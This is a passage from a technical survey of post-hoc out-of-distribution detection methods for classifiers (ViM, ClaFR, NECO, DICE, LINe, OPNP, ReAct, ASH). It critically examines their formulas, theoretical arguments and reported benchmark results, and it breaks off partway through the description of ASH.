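The residual alone detects textures far better than energy does, but it does worse on iNaturalist's images of plants and animals, which have the smallest average residual of the four datasets (4.65, against 8.16 for textures). The residual also lacks the logits' information about which class an input resembles. ViM combines the residual with energy and outperforms each of them on every dataset in this test.

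ViM stays close to the ID-only restriction. Wang and colleagues computed $\alpha$ from training images and set the principal space to 1,000 dimensions for networks with more than 1,500 features and 512 for the others. Performance changed little across a wide range of numbers of dimensions.

How much ViM helps depends on the network. For a ViT pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset, the average AUROC rose only from 94.9% with energy to 96.2% with ViM.

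### ClaFR and the span of the output weights

ViM needs training images to find its principal space. ClaFR, a method that a separate group, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed, needs only the output weights. It applies a singular value decomposition, $W = U \Sigma V^\top$, which lists perpendicular directions in feature space in order of their influence on the logits. ClaFR keeps the first $m$ directions, whose singular values make up about 90% of the total, as the columns of a matrix $U_M$. It projects each feature vector onto them and measures how much the projection misses:

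$$e(x) = -\lVert U_M U_M^\top h - h \rVert = -\sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 - \lVert U_M^\top h \rVert^2}$$

The score that ClaFR finally uses is the length of the projection:

$$S_{\text{ClaFR}}(x) = \lVert U_M^\top h \rVert$$

Wang and colleagues describe the second formula as another form of the reconstruction error, but the two can rank inputs differently. If we keep both directions in the three-feature example, the reconstruction error is 0 for the cat and 3.46 for the apple, but both have a projection of length 2.83. The formulas are guaranteed to rank inputs the same way only if all feature vectors have the same length. If we rescale the feature vectors to length one, the projections have length 1 for the cat and 0.63 for the apple, the same values as under NuSA.

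ClaFR's published pseudocode rescales the features in its first step but uses the original features in its last. Without rescaling, the logits and the output layer alone determine the projection, because $U_M^\top h = \Sigma_M^{-1} V_M^\top (W^\top h)$. The score would then be a new summary of the logits and use nothing from the ignored directions.

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, ClaFR averages 89.2% AUROC and 41.8% FPR95 across the five OOD datasets, compared with 85.0% and 49.8% for energy. For both metrics, the paper's printed average for energy is a point higher than its individual results imply. ViM averages 83.6% AUROC on the same network, below energy, so its large gain on BiT does not carry over to every residual network.

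That ResNet-50 was trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. An ordinary classifier's features may be less orderly. On the MobileNet in the comparison, which used the official pretrained weights, ClaFR reached an average AUROC of 83.6%, compared with 82.9% for ASH and 75.1% for energy. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD set, ClaFR reached 75.3%, compared with 72.2% for energy.

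### Does neural collapse erase the signal?

If training continues after a network classifies every training image correctly, the features of each class gather more tightly around their mean. Papyan and colleagues named this "neural collapse" in 2020. The class means also become equally long and equally far apart, so the means of three classes form an equilateral triangle. Each class's output weights line up with its mean, and the classifier increasingly assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

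Such a network has discarded much of the information its hidden layers could have kept. If the collapse were complete in a ten-class network, every training image would have one of ten feature vectors, which can carry at most 3.3 bits of information. Details such as breed, pose and background would be lost. A dog with the traits the network uses to identify cats would get the same vector as a cat, and no detector applied afterwards could tell them apart.

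In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. They argue that the network never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. They did not measure neural collapse, so the experiment does not show that late training removed a signal the network once had.

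Collapse describes the training images, however, and does not determine where other inputs go. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, found that it may even make unfamiliar inputs easier to spot. They trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT on CIFAR-10, and used CIFAR-100 and house numbers as OOD inputs. As training went on, the mean feature vector of the OOD inputs moved towards a right angle with the mean of every ID class. Their score measures how much of a feature vector lies in the principal space of the ID features. With the columns of $P$ as perpendicular unit vectors spanning that space,

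$$S_{\text{NECO}}(x) = \frac{\lVert P^\top h(x) \rVert}{\lVert h(x) \rVert}$$

For transformers, they multiply this by the maximum logit.

Collapse should help such a score, because the loss of variation within classes removes noise as well as information. Once the class means line up with the output weights, the ID features have almost no $h_\perp$ left, so even a modest component outside the ID space makes an input stand out.

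Ben Ammar and colleagues give a theorem that, under complete collapse and exact right angles, the *mean* of the OOD features has a NECO score of zero, while every ID input has a score above zero. They acknowledge that individual OOD inputs can still have nonzero scores. Suppose two ID classes are at $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(-1, 0, 0)$, with half the OOD inputs at $(1, 0, 0.1)$ and half at $(-1, 0, 0.1)$. The OOD mean is $(0, 0, 0.1)$, exactly at right angles to both classes, but each OOD input has a score of 0.995, almost the same as the ID inputs' score of 1.

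In experiments with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO raised AUROC over energy from 76.4% to 88.6% on house numbers, an easy case, but lowered it from 75.3% to 70.3% on CIFAR-10, a hard one. NECO also performed poorly on DeiT, a transformer that learns partly by imitating another network.

These findings are compatible with the late decline that Zhu and colleagues saw, because they measured it with the energy score, which does not use directions outside the span of the weights. Detection by angle could improve over the same epochs in which detection by energy gets worse. But a feature-based score declined in the text classifiers that Colombo and colleagues studied, which suggests that this does not happen in every network.

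### What a reader trained on OOD labels finds

ViM, ClaFR and NECO each assume where the signal lies. One can estimate how much signal the features hold in total by training a linear classifier on them with both ID and OOD labels. This supervised reader is useful only as a diagnostic, because it needs OOD examples, which an ID-only method lacks.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, made this comparison in 19 settings with three transformer models and seven datasets of images, text and scanned documents. The work is a single-author preprint from July 2026. It began as an audit of a detector that measures how a network reacts to damage. The detector switches off random sets of attention heads, the units with which a transformer combines information from different parts of an input. It runs each input once through the intact network and once under each of 25 fixed masks.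 From these 26 runs it collects 77 numbers:

- 25 for how far each mask moves the feature vector
- 25 for how each mask changes its length
- 26 for the distances to the ID class means
- one for how often the nearest class mean changes.

A Mahalanobis-type score, fitted on ID inputs only, turns the 77 numbers into a detection score.

On a set of scanned documents from the tobacco industry, this detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance, because of a leak in the benchmark. The benchmark used memos as the OOD class, but the network had trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents. The detector therefore correctly gave memos high familiarity scores, which the benchmark counted as errors. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 91.1%. The correction required retraining 35 networks, 20 for documents and 15 for text.

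In the corrected settings, the supervised reader separated the groups with an AUROC of 87% to 100%. The table shows six of the twelve settings that the paper lists in full. The mask detector and the supervised reader use the 77 numbers, while Mahalanobis and nearest neighbour use the ordinary features.

| ID data and OOD inputs | Mask detector | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Supervised reader |
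|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Film reviews, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 83.7% | 89.8% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Documents, memos | 91.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 98.5% |
| Documents, résumés | 88.8% | 88.0% | 88.3% | 99.2% |
| Newsgroup posts, Mac hardware | 59.5% | 51.4% | 57.1% | 88.2% |
| Film reviews, news (noise instead of masks) | 79.9% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

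The table supports a weaker claim than Balachandran's conclusion that the signal is "decodable but not detectable". The gap between the reader and the best ID-only detector is 29 points for the Mac hardware posts, but it disappears for house numbers, and in the last row Mahalanobis scores higher than the reader. Most near-OOD gaps are between 2 and 10 points. Balachandran also withdrew an earlier claim that the gap grows as OOD inputs become more similar to ID ones, after finding that the similarity measure was itself a detection score.

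The reader's validation is a larger concern. The preprint mentions a held-out split for a separate set of 52 tests, but not for these 19 settings. A linear reader of 77 numbers can fit differences that exist only in its sample. If it were trained and tested on the same 200 ID and 200 OOD inputs, all drawn from one distribution, its AUROC would still average about 75%. The shrinkage Balachandran applies would reduce this effect but not remove it. Some of the gap in the 19 settings could therefore be overfitting, and some could come from comparing 77 numbers with ordinary features.

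The 52 tests avoid both problems because the reader and the ID-only detectors use the same ordinary features, and the reader is tested on held-out inputs. The next table shows some of the results, with the better of Mahalanobis and nearest neighbour in the last column.

| Network | ID data | OOD inputs | Supervised reader | Best ID-only detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.2% | 92.6% |
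| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 91.9% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 100.0% | 88.3% |

Given these figures, the gap is probably real, and its size varies greatly between networks. The figures come from four fine-tuned networks, and the repeated runs changed only how the reader's data was split. The reader also learns any difference between two datasets, including sharpness or framing, which have nothing to do with new classes. Its AUROC is therefore a generous estimate of the signal that a detector of unfamiliar classes should be able to use.

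### Why ID data do not show which direction matters

A supervised reader has an advantage because it can learn which features distinguish OOD inputs from ID inputs. Suppose the features are independent and, for ID inputs, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. OOD inputs differ only in that one feature is higher by 3. A reader that scores inputs by that feature alone, with higher values counted as more OOD, has an AUROC of 98.3%. The Mahalanobis score adds up squared deviations over all features, so noise in the other features obscures the shift. Its AUROC is 96.7% with one feature, about 69% with 77 and about 58% with 512.

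Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that this dilution matters in real networks. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they used both ID and OOD features to find the directions with the most variation. When the Mahalanobis score kept only the top directions, with their number chosen to work best for each OOD dataset, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best choice for one OOD dataset did not always suit others. For a small ViT, the 32 directions that helped detect one set of unfamiliar objects made detection of textures and iNaturalist images markedly worse.

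ViM and NECO drop or isolate feature directions based on how ID features vary. This choice is a guess about where unfamiliar inputs will differ. It works well for textures but poorly for some near-OOD inputs, and ID data cannot show in advance which kind a deployed classifier will encounter.

Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that ID-trained detectors measure the wrong things. Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and logit-based detectors measure how uncertain the network's prediction is among the known classes. Neither measures whether the input belongs to a new class. For example, ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes produce uncertain predictions, and logit-based scores separate them from out-of-distribution images with an AUROC of only about 60%. A network can also make confident predictions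 on striped textures that belong to none of its classes.

Even a more accurate model of the ID data may not improve OOD detection. In an example from the same paper, ID inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and OOD inputs follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact model of the ID data ranks inputs by their closeness to 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model wrongly centred far below 0 ranks lower inputs as more likely to be ID, which gives 92.1%.

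Training on outliers does not guarantee that a network will detect other outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unfamiliar". The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice.

The argument shows that an ID-trained classifier is not guaranteed to have the features it needs, as in the example of the dogs among the cats. ID-only detectors can still be useful, because a detector can answer the wrong question and still usually be right about whether an input is OOD. The error that Li and colleagues call "irreducible" is not a strict limit either, because they estimate it with a linear classifier, and a nonlinear one might separate features that a linear one cannot. The estimate also applies only to one fixed network. Forgetting, retraining or a different training recipe can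 change the features, so a limit for post-hoc detectors on the finished network does not apply to those methods.

### What the learnability theorems rule out

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of their 2022 conference paper, ask when success is possible in principle. An algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled ID inputs and returns a ranking of all possible inputs. Detection is learnable, as measured by AUROC, if some algorithm satisfies

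$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\sup_r \text{AUROC}(r; D) - \text{AUROC}(A(S); D)\right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every pair $D$ of ID and OOD distributions under consideration, with $\epsilon(n)$ shrinking to zero as $n$ grows. The supremum is the best AUROC that any allowed ranking $r$ achieves on that pair. The algorithm must therefore approach the best possible detector for each kind of outlier, without having seen any.

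No algorithm can do this if all distributions are possible. In the example above with normal distributions, the OOD inputs could centre on −2 instead of 2. If they centre on 2, ranking smaller numbers as more familiar is best and gives an AUROC of 92.1%. If they centre on −2, the reverse ranking is best and gives the same AUROC. The ID samples look the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which ranking is right. The best compromise is to rank numbers closer to 0 as more familiar, which gives 85.5% in both cases. Any algorithm must therefore fall at least 6.6 points short of the best AUROC in one of the two cases, however many ID inputs it has.

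ID and OOD inputs overlap in this example, but ruling out overlap does not guarantee that detection is learnable. For detectors built from fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, so a detector could in principle memorise every ID image and reject everything else. But there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of the size used in CIFAR, so this approach has no practical value.

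Their positive results cover narrower sets of distributions. They give a necessary and sufficient condition for learnability when only finitely many ID distributions are possible. They conclude that detection is learnable for images when the OOD inputs clearly differ in both class and style (the far-OOD case). They also advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability, which requires one rate $\epsilon(n)$ for all distributions. Under non-uniform learnability, the number of samples needed can depend on the distribution, and OOD detection becomes learnable in several cases where the stricter definition made it impossible. This helps when a detector only needs more data in some worlds than in others. It cannot help in the example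 with centres at 2 and −2, where no amount of ID data can show which world is the real one.

The theorems thus rule out a universal guarantee, but they do not limit how well a particular classifier can detect a particular kind of outlier. They also leave open the possibility of recovering a signal that a network has lost. Zhu and colleagues trained their epoch-60 network on ID data alone, so its level of detection was attainable without outliers. However, they used OOD images to determine that epoch 60 was better than epoch 100.

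## Masking weights by their contribution on ID data

Changing the output weights changes which directions in feature space the output layer ignores. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021), short for Directed Sparsification, does this without any training. It sets most of the output weights to zero and computes the energy score from the rest. The hidden layers stay the same, so any improvement must come from information already in the features.

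### How DICE chooses its mask

A logit is a sum over features, to which feature $i$ adds its weight times its activation. Sun and Li call this product the feature's contribution. DICE averages it over the $n$ training images:

$$V_{ic} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_{ic}\, h_i(x_k)$$

It then keeps the weights with the largest values of $V_{ic}$ and zeroes the others. With $M$ as the resulting mask, the logits for detection are

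$$f^{\text{DICE}}(x) = (M \odot W)^\top h(x) + b$$

The average covers all training images, not just those of class $c$, so DICE needs no labels to compute it.

Suppose a class has weights (1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1). Its images have average activations of (3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and an OOD input has activations of (0.5, 4, 1, 6).

| | Contributions | Logit, all weights | Logit, first weight only |
|---|---|---|---|
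| ID | 3, 0.1, −0.05, 0.05 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| OOD | 0.5, 0.8, −0.1, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The OOD input gets most of its logit from features that matter little for ID images. Keeping only the first weight widens the gap between the two logits from 1.3 to 2.5.

A mask can also make the output layer sensitive to directions it otherwise ignores. In the earlier cat and truck example, a cat with features (2, 0, 2) and an apple with features (4, 2, 0) had identical logits. If the training set has equally many cats and trucks, the average features are (1, 1, 2), and the two largest contributions both come from the third feature, one for each class. If the mask keeps only those two weights, the cat has an energy score of 2.69 and the apple 0.69. But the masked layer can no longer distinguish cats from trucks, so the original layer is still needed to predict the label.

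### Results and the choice of masking rate

Sun and Li tested DICE on a DenseNet-101 for CIFAR and a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Compared with the energy score on the same networks, DICE lowered average FPR95 from 26.6% to 20.8% on CIFAR-10, from 68.5% to 49.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 58.4% to 34.8% on ImageNet. It raised AUROC from 94.6% to 95.2% on CIFAR-10, from 81.2% to 87.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.2% to 90.8% on ImageNet. None of the OOD datasets was chosen to resemble the training classes closely, so these results provide little evidence of how well DICE detects near-OOD inputs.

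The next table shows how the result depends on the share of weights removed. The accuracy figures apply only if the masked layer also assigns the labels.

| Weights removed | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.55% | 94.50% | 58.41% | 75.20% |
| 10% | 21.92% | 94.33% | 40.25% | 73.38% |
| 30% | 21.75% | 94.35% | 34.70% | 73.57% |
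| 70% | 21.76% | 94.35% | 34.75% | 73.82% |
| 90% | 21.76% | 94.38% | 40.10% | 73.36% |
| 99% | 57.57% | 60.81% | 75.79% | 63.28% |

Sun and Li used images of pure Gaussian noise to choose the masking rate, and removed 90% of the weights for CIFAR and 70% for ImageNet. Noise images are technically OOD inputs, but anyone can generate them without knowing what a deployed classifier will encounter. The masking rate also matters little on CIFAR-10, where every rate from 10% to 90% gives nearly the same FPR95. DICE therefore comes close to using only ID data.

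### The first tenth of the weights

Removing the first 10% of weights accounts for 18 of the 24 points gained on ImageNet and nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-10. In both networks, the features are averages of activations that cannot be negative, so a contribution is negative exactly when its weight is. The first weights removed are therefore almost certainly strongly negative, so they lower a class's logit when the corresponding feature is active.

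Removing the first 10% of the weights lowers ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points, and removing a further 80% barely lowers it further. This does not fit well with Sun and Li's description of the removed weights as unimportant.

One of their ablations also supports this. On CIFAR-100, keeping only the weights with the most positive and most negative contributions gave an FPR95 of 59.9%, while keeping only the most positive gave 49.7%.

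This may be because, without negative weights, more activation can only raise the logits. The energy score then depends more on how strongly an input activates the features overall. That would help when ID images activate the features more than OOD images do, but Sun and Li did not test this explanation.

### The variance-reduction argument

Sun and Li's own explanation concerns noise. For OOD inputs, they treat the contributions $v_1, \dots, v_m$ to one class's logit as random variables with variances $\sigma_i^2$, sorted from the lowest average ID contribution to the highest. If the contributions are independent and DICE drops the first $t$, then

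$$\text{Var}[f_c] - \text{Var}[f_c^{\text{DICE}}] = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \sigma_i^2$$

The logit therefore varies less across OOD inputs, so fewer of them should have a logit high enough to be mistaken for ID.

Independence is a strong assumption, because features in a trained network often respond to the same things. Without it, the reduction is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sum_{j=i+1}^{m} \text{Cov}(v_i, v_j)$$

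Dropping weights can also increase the variance of the output. If two features are always equally active and have weights of 1 and −1, their contributions cancel and add no variance. Dropping the negative weight leaves the other contribution free to vary. This is plausible in DICE because it removes negative weights first. Sun and Li checked the covariances between contributions for the airplane class of their CIFAR-10 network, with house numbers as OOD inputs. Most were close to zero, and the variance fell.

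But lower variance alone does not guarantee better detection. Suppose a logit is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs, and the means are 1.3 apart. The AUROC is then 72%. If masking halves the OOD standard deviation, AUROC rises to 96% if the gap between the means widens to 2.5, but falls to 64% if the gap narrows to 0.5. The lemma covers only the variance, so the argument also needs evidence about the means. On CIFAR-100, Sun and Li found that removing 90% of the weights increased the gap between the average maximum logits of ID and OOD inputs from 6.67 to 7.92.

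The lemma also concerns the logit of one fixed class, whereas the energy score mostly follows the highest logit. This difference may strengthen the case for DICE. If an OOD input's 1,000 logits vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, the highest is on average about 6.5 above their mean, compared with about 3.2 for a standard deviation of 1. Less noise would therefore lower the scores of OOD inputs. It should lower the scores of ID inputs less, because their highest logit depends more on real evidence for the class.

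The argument fails when OOD inputs activate the same features as ID inputs. In the first example, an OOD input with activations (3, 0.5, 5, 0.5) would match the average ID image except in the third feature, which has a small negative weight. With all four weights, its logit is 2.65, compared with 3.1 for the ID image. With only the first weight, both logits are 3, because the mask removes the weight on the only feature that differs. A pickup truck shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier could be such an input.

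DICE made detection worse on one dataset in Sun and Li's tests. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it raised the FPR95 for photographs of places from 39% to about 49%, which isn't visible in the average over six datasets. These photographs often contain sky, water or roads, as do CIFAR-10's pictures of airplanes, ships and cars, so shared features are a plausible cause.

### Why a random mask does not work

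Sun and Li also removed the same share of weights at random. This raised FPR95 from 58.4% to 76.3% on ImageNet and from 26.6% to 62.1% on CIFAR-10. Removing the weights with the smallest absolute values, as in ordinary pruning, lowered FPR95 slightly on ImageNet, to 52.8%, but far less than DICE did. The benefit therefore depends on which weights the mask removes.

The random mask in Unleashing Mask does not have this problem, because it is used only to set a target loss, not to score inputs. UMAP's learned mask is more like DICE's because it is also used for detection. But it can switch off weights throughout the network and so change the features, whereas DICE changes only how the output layer uses them.

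It is unclear whether DICE recovers the signal that Zhu and colleagues saw disappear late in training. Applying it to their networks from epochs 60 and 100 would help to answer this. If DICE undoes the late decline, it should narrow the gap in OOD detection performance between the two networks. If it improves both equally, it corrects a weakness that predates the decline.

### LINe: a different mask for each predicted class

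DICE uses one mask for every input, while *LINe* (Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023) chooses a mask according to the class the network predicts. *LINe* starts from the observation that in-distribution ImageNet images activate most of the neurons in the last hidden layer, while textures and iNaturalist images activate fewer.

To find the important neurons for class $l$, LINe estimates how much the output would change if each neuron were switched off. It averages this over the $n_l$ training images of the class:

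$$C_{il} = \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{x \in l} \left| h_i(x)\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial h_i} \right|$$

Ahn and colleagues present this as an approximation to the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a player's effect over every possible team. If $f$ is the logit of class $l$, the approximation is exact but adds little, because the logit is a sum and each neuron has the same effect whichever others are present. The formula then reduces to $|w_{il}|\,h_i(x)$, the absolute value of the contribution used in DICE. LINe differs from DICE in that it averages over one class at a time.

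For a new input, LINe works as follows:

1. The full network predicts a class $l$.
2. LINe caps large activations at a fixed value and keeps only the neurons with the highest $C_{il}$.
3. It ranks the output weights by $C_{il}$ times the signed weight, keeps the highest, and computes the energy score.

The second ranking uses signed weights, so LINe also tends to drop negative ones. Because the masks are class-specific, a misclassified ID image gets the mask for the wrong class, which could lower its score.

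The table compares LINe with DICE on DenseNet networks. Each cell gives FPR95 and then AUROC, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 26.6% / 94.6% | 68.5% / 81.2% |
| DICE | 20.8% / 95.2% | 49.7% / 87.2% |
| DICE with capped activations | 16.5% / 96.6% | 49.6% / 85.1% |
| LINe | 14.7% / 97.0% | 35.7% / 88.7% |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because LINe caps activations too. In that comparison, LINe's lead in FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is only 1.8 points, close to the 1.6-point standard deviation that Sun and Li report for DICE over five runs. The lead on CIFAR-100 is 14 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Class-specific masks may matter more when there are more classes, because an average over 100 classes describes each class less well than an average over 10 does.

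### Removing the most sensitive weights too

DICE and LINe keep what contributes most. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, remove weights at both extremes. Their method, OPNP, measures how sensitive the energy is to each output weight, averaged over the training images:

$$M_{ic} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left| \frac{\partial E(x_k)}{\partial w_{ic}} \right|$$

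It zeroes the weights with the lowest and highest values. It also zeroes whole neurons with the lowest and highest sensitivity, which is the average of $M_{ic}$ over the classes.

In the output layer, the derivative of the energy with respect to $w_{ic}$ has magnitude $p_c(x)\,|h_i(x)|$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. A weight is therefore sensitive if its feature $h_i$ is very active on images that the network assigns to class $c$. Because the probabilities add up to one, a neuron's sensitivity is its average absolute activation divided by the number of classes. Pruning neurons this way requires no gradients and does not depend on the size of the output weights.

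OPNP can remove the weights that DICE keeps. In the four-weight example, the first feature is by far the most active on ID images. Removing it would reverse the ranking, with an ID logit of 0.1 and an OOD logit of 1.3. OPNP can work on ResNet-50 only because the features that remain, out of 2,048, still separate ID from OOD images well enough.

Chen and colleagues argue that the weights least sensitive on ID data are more sensitive on OOD data, so removing them lowers OOD logits more. They measured average sensitivities of 0.00024 on OOD data and 0.00018 on ID data, which agrees with the first claim. The claim about logits is less secure because their formula uses the absolute value of each weight. It therefore treats removing a negative weight as lowering the logit, when removing one actually raises it. They also argue that pruning the most sensitive weights makes the network's output change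 less sharply with its weights, which should help it generalise. They acknowledge that the method lacks a theoretical guarantee.

The ImageNet results are strong on both architectures. Each cell again gives FPR95 and then AUROC.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.4% / 86.2% | 32.1% / 92.7% |
| DICE | 34.8% / 90.8% | 28.4% / 93.9% |
| OPNP, weights only | 34.0% / 92.8% | 24.5% / 94.2% |
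| OPNP, neurons only | 29.1% / 93.6% | 26.2% / 93.6% |
| OPNP, both | 25.9% / 94.2% | 25.2% / 94.2% |

With a ResNet-50, OPNP lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 9.1% to 6.6% for CIFAR-10 and from 29.1% to 24.7% for CIFAR-100. The method needs little ID data. Pruning only weights gave an FPR95 of 32.6% on scene photographs from the SUN dataset when it used 1% of the ImageNet training images, and 30.4% when it used all of them.

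Classification depends heavily on the most sensitive weights. Removing the top 1% lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 71.6%, while removing the bottom 40% lowered it only to 75.1%. As with DICE, a system can avoid this loss by taking its predicted labels from the original layer.

OPNP relies much more on OOD data than DICE does. Chen and colleagues chose its four pruning rates from a grid of 3,528 possible combinations, using 50,000 ID test images and 50,000 OOD images from ImageNet-21k, even though they describe post-hoc detection as requiring no OOD samples. The ID images also appear to be the same ones used in the final test. DICE had only one rate, chosen from six values using noise. Its FPR95 on ResNet-50 is 9 points worse than OPNP's, but this gap reflects the difference in tuning as well as in method.

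The tuning may account for little of OPNP's gain over the unmasked network, because Chen and colleagues found that a wide range of rates worked across their OOD datasets. Still, they advise trying different combinations of rates for different tasks, and a user without OOD images has no good way to choose among them.

### Later tests on other networks

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DICE and LINe as baselines for their own training method in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 and AUROC.

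| Network and ID data | Energy | DICE | LINe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 26.7% / 93.2% | 36.6% / 90.7% | 43.0% / 89.4% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 31.0% / 92.1% | 33.3% / 89.3% | 27.4% / 92.3% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 69.4% / 83.6% | 68.1% / 83.5% | 54.5% / 86.3% |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 69.0% / 85.0% | 67.7% / 82.6% | 65.1% / 85.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 59.9% / 88.2% | 36.5% / 92.1% | 36.2% / 92.0% |

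The large gain for ResNet-50 replicates, but the CIFAR gains mostly do not. DICE has a lower AUROC than plain energy in all four CIFAR settings, and LINe does much worse than energy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34. Researchers often tune baselines less carefully than their own method, which could explain part of this. That explanation is weak for DICE, because the masking rate made little difference in Sun and Li's CIFAR-10 tests.

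Masking can even help one architecture and hurt another on the same OOD dataset. With CIFAR-100 classifiers and scene photographs from iSUN as OOD data, DICE lowered FPR95 from 74.5% to 48.7% on Sun and Li's DenseNet but raised it from 61.8% to 86.0% on Ye and colleagues' ResNet-34. Whether the removed weights carry noise or useful evidence therefore depends on the network as well as the OOD inputs, and can't be determined from average contributions on ID data.

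The training recipe also affects how well DICE works. DICE was among the weaker detectors in the ResNet-50 comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, but it performed at or near its best on the network with the original training recipe. They suspect that detectors like DICE are over-specialised to standard training, which researchers usually use when developing them. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation for DICE's weak results, because their validation set included OOD images. Neither they nor Ye and colleagues tested OPNP, so the evidence that it outperforms DICE still comes from Chen and colleagues.

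## Clipping and rescaling activations

A detector can also change the activations that the output weights multiply, leaving the weights themselves unchanged. ReAct, ASH and SCALE do this for each input just before the output layer, and then usually compute the energy score. ReAct caps the largest activations, ASH sets the small ones to zero and enlarges the rest, and SCALE enlarges all of them.

### ReAct caps large activations

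Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, compared the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on familiar and unfamiliar images. On ImageNet images, every feature had roughly the same average activation. On iNaturalist images, the averages varied much more between features, and some were very high. A few such spikes can give an unfamiliar image a large logit. ReAct replaces every activation above a cap $c$ with $c$:

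$$h_i^{\text{ReAct}}(x) = \min(h_i(x),\, c), \qquad f^{\text{ReAct}}(x) = W^\top h^{\text{ReAct}}(x) + b$$

The cap is a percentile of the activations on ID data, so a 90th-percentile cap affects a tenth of them.

A simplified version of the paper's theoretical model shows why clipping should lower OOD scores more than ID scores. Activations are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 for ID inputs and 1 for OOD inputs, and negative values are set to zero. The average activation is then 0.50 for ID inputs and 0.70 for OOD inputs. With a cap at 1, both averages are 0.50, a reduction of less than 1% for ID inputs and 28% for OOD inputs.

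The table shows results for the ResNet-50, averaged over four OOD datasets. The accuracy applies if the capped network also assigns the labels.

| Percentile | Cap | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | – | 58.4% | 86.2% | 75.1% |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.6% | 90.5% | 75.1% |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.4% | 92.4% | 74.8% |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.4% | 93.0% | 73.8% |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.5% | 89.5% | 71.9% |
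| 65th | 0.50 | 74.6% | 74.1% | 67.1% |

Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile using images of Gaussian noise, as in DICE, so ReAct needs almost nothing beyond ID data. A user who picked the 95th percentile without tuning would still get most of the benefit.

The gain varies widely between OOD datasets. FPR95 fell from 55.7% to 20.4% on iNaturalist but only from 53.7% to 47.3% on textures. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 fell only slightly, from 35.6% to 32.9%. Capping worked best at the last hidden layer. Earlier layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, which appear in both familiar and unfamiliar images.

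### ASH deletes small activations and enlarges the rest

ASH, short for activation shaping, is a method by Djurisic and colleagues. It compares the activations within a single input, whereas ReAct compares them with a cap fixed in advance. Let $P_p(h)$ be the $p$-th percentile of one input's own activations. ASH adds up all the activations, adds up those above the percentile, and takes the ratio:

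$$Q = \sum_i h_i, \qquad Q_p = \sum_{h_i > P_p(h)} h_i, \qquad r = \frac{Q}{Q_p}$$

It then deletes the activations at or below the percentile and multiplies the others by $e^r$:

$$h_i^{\text{ASH}} = \begin{cases} e^{r} h_i & \text{if } h_i > P_p(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

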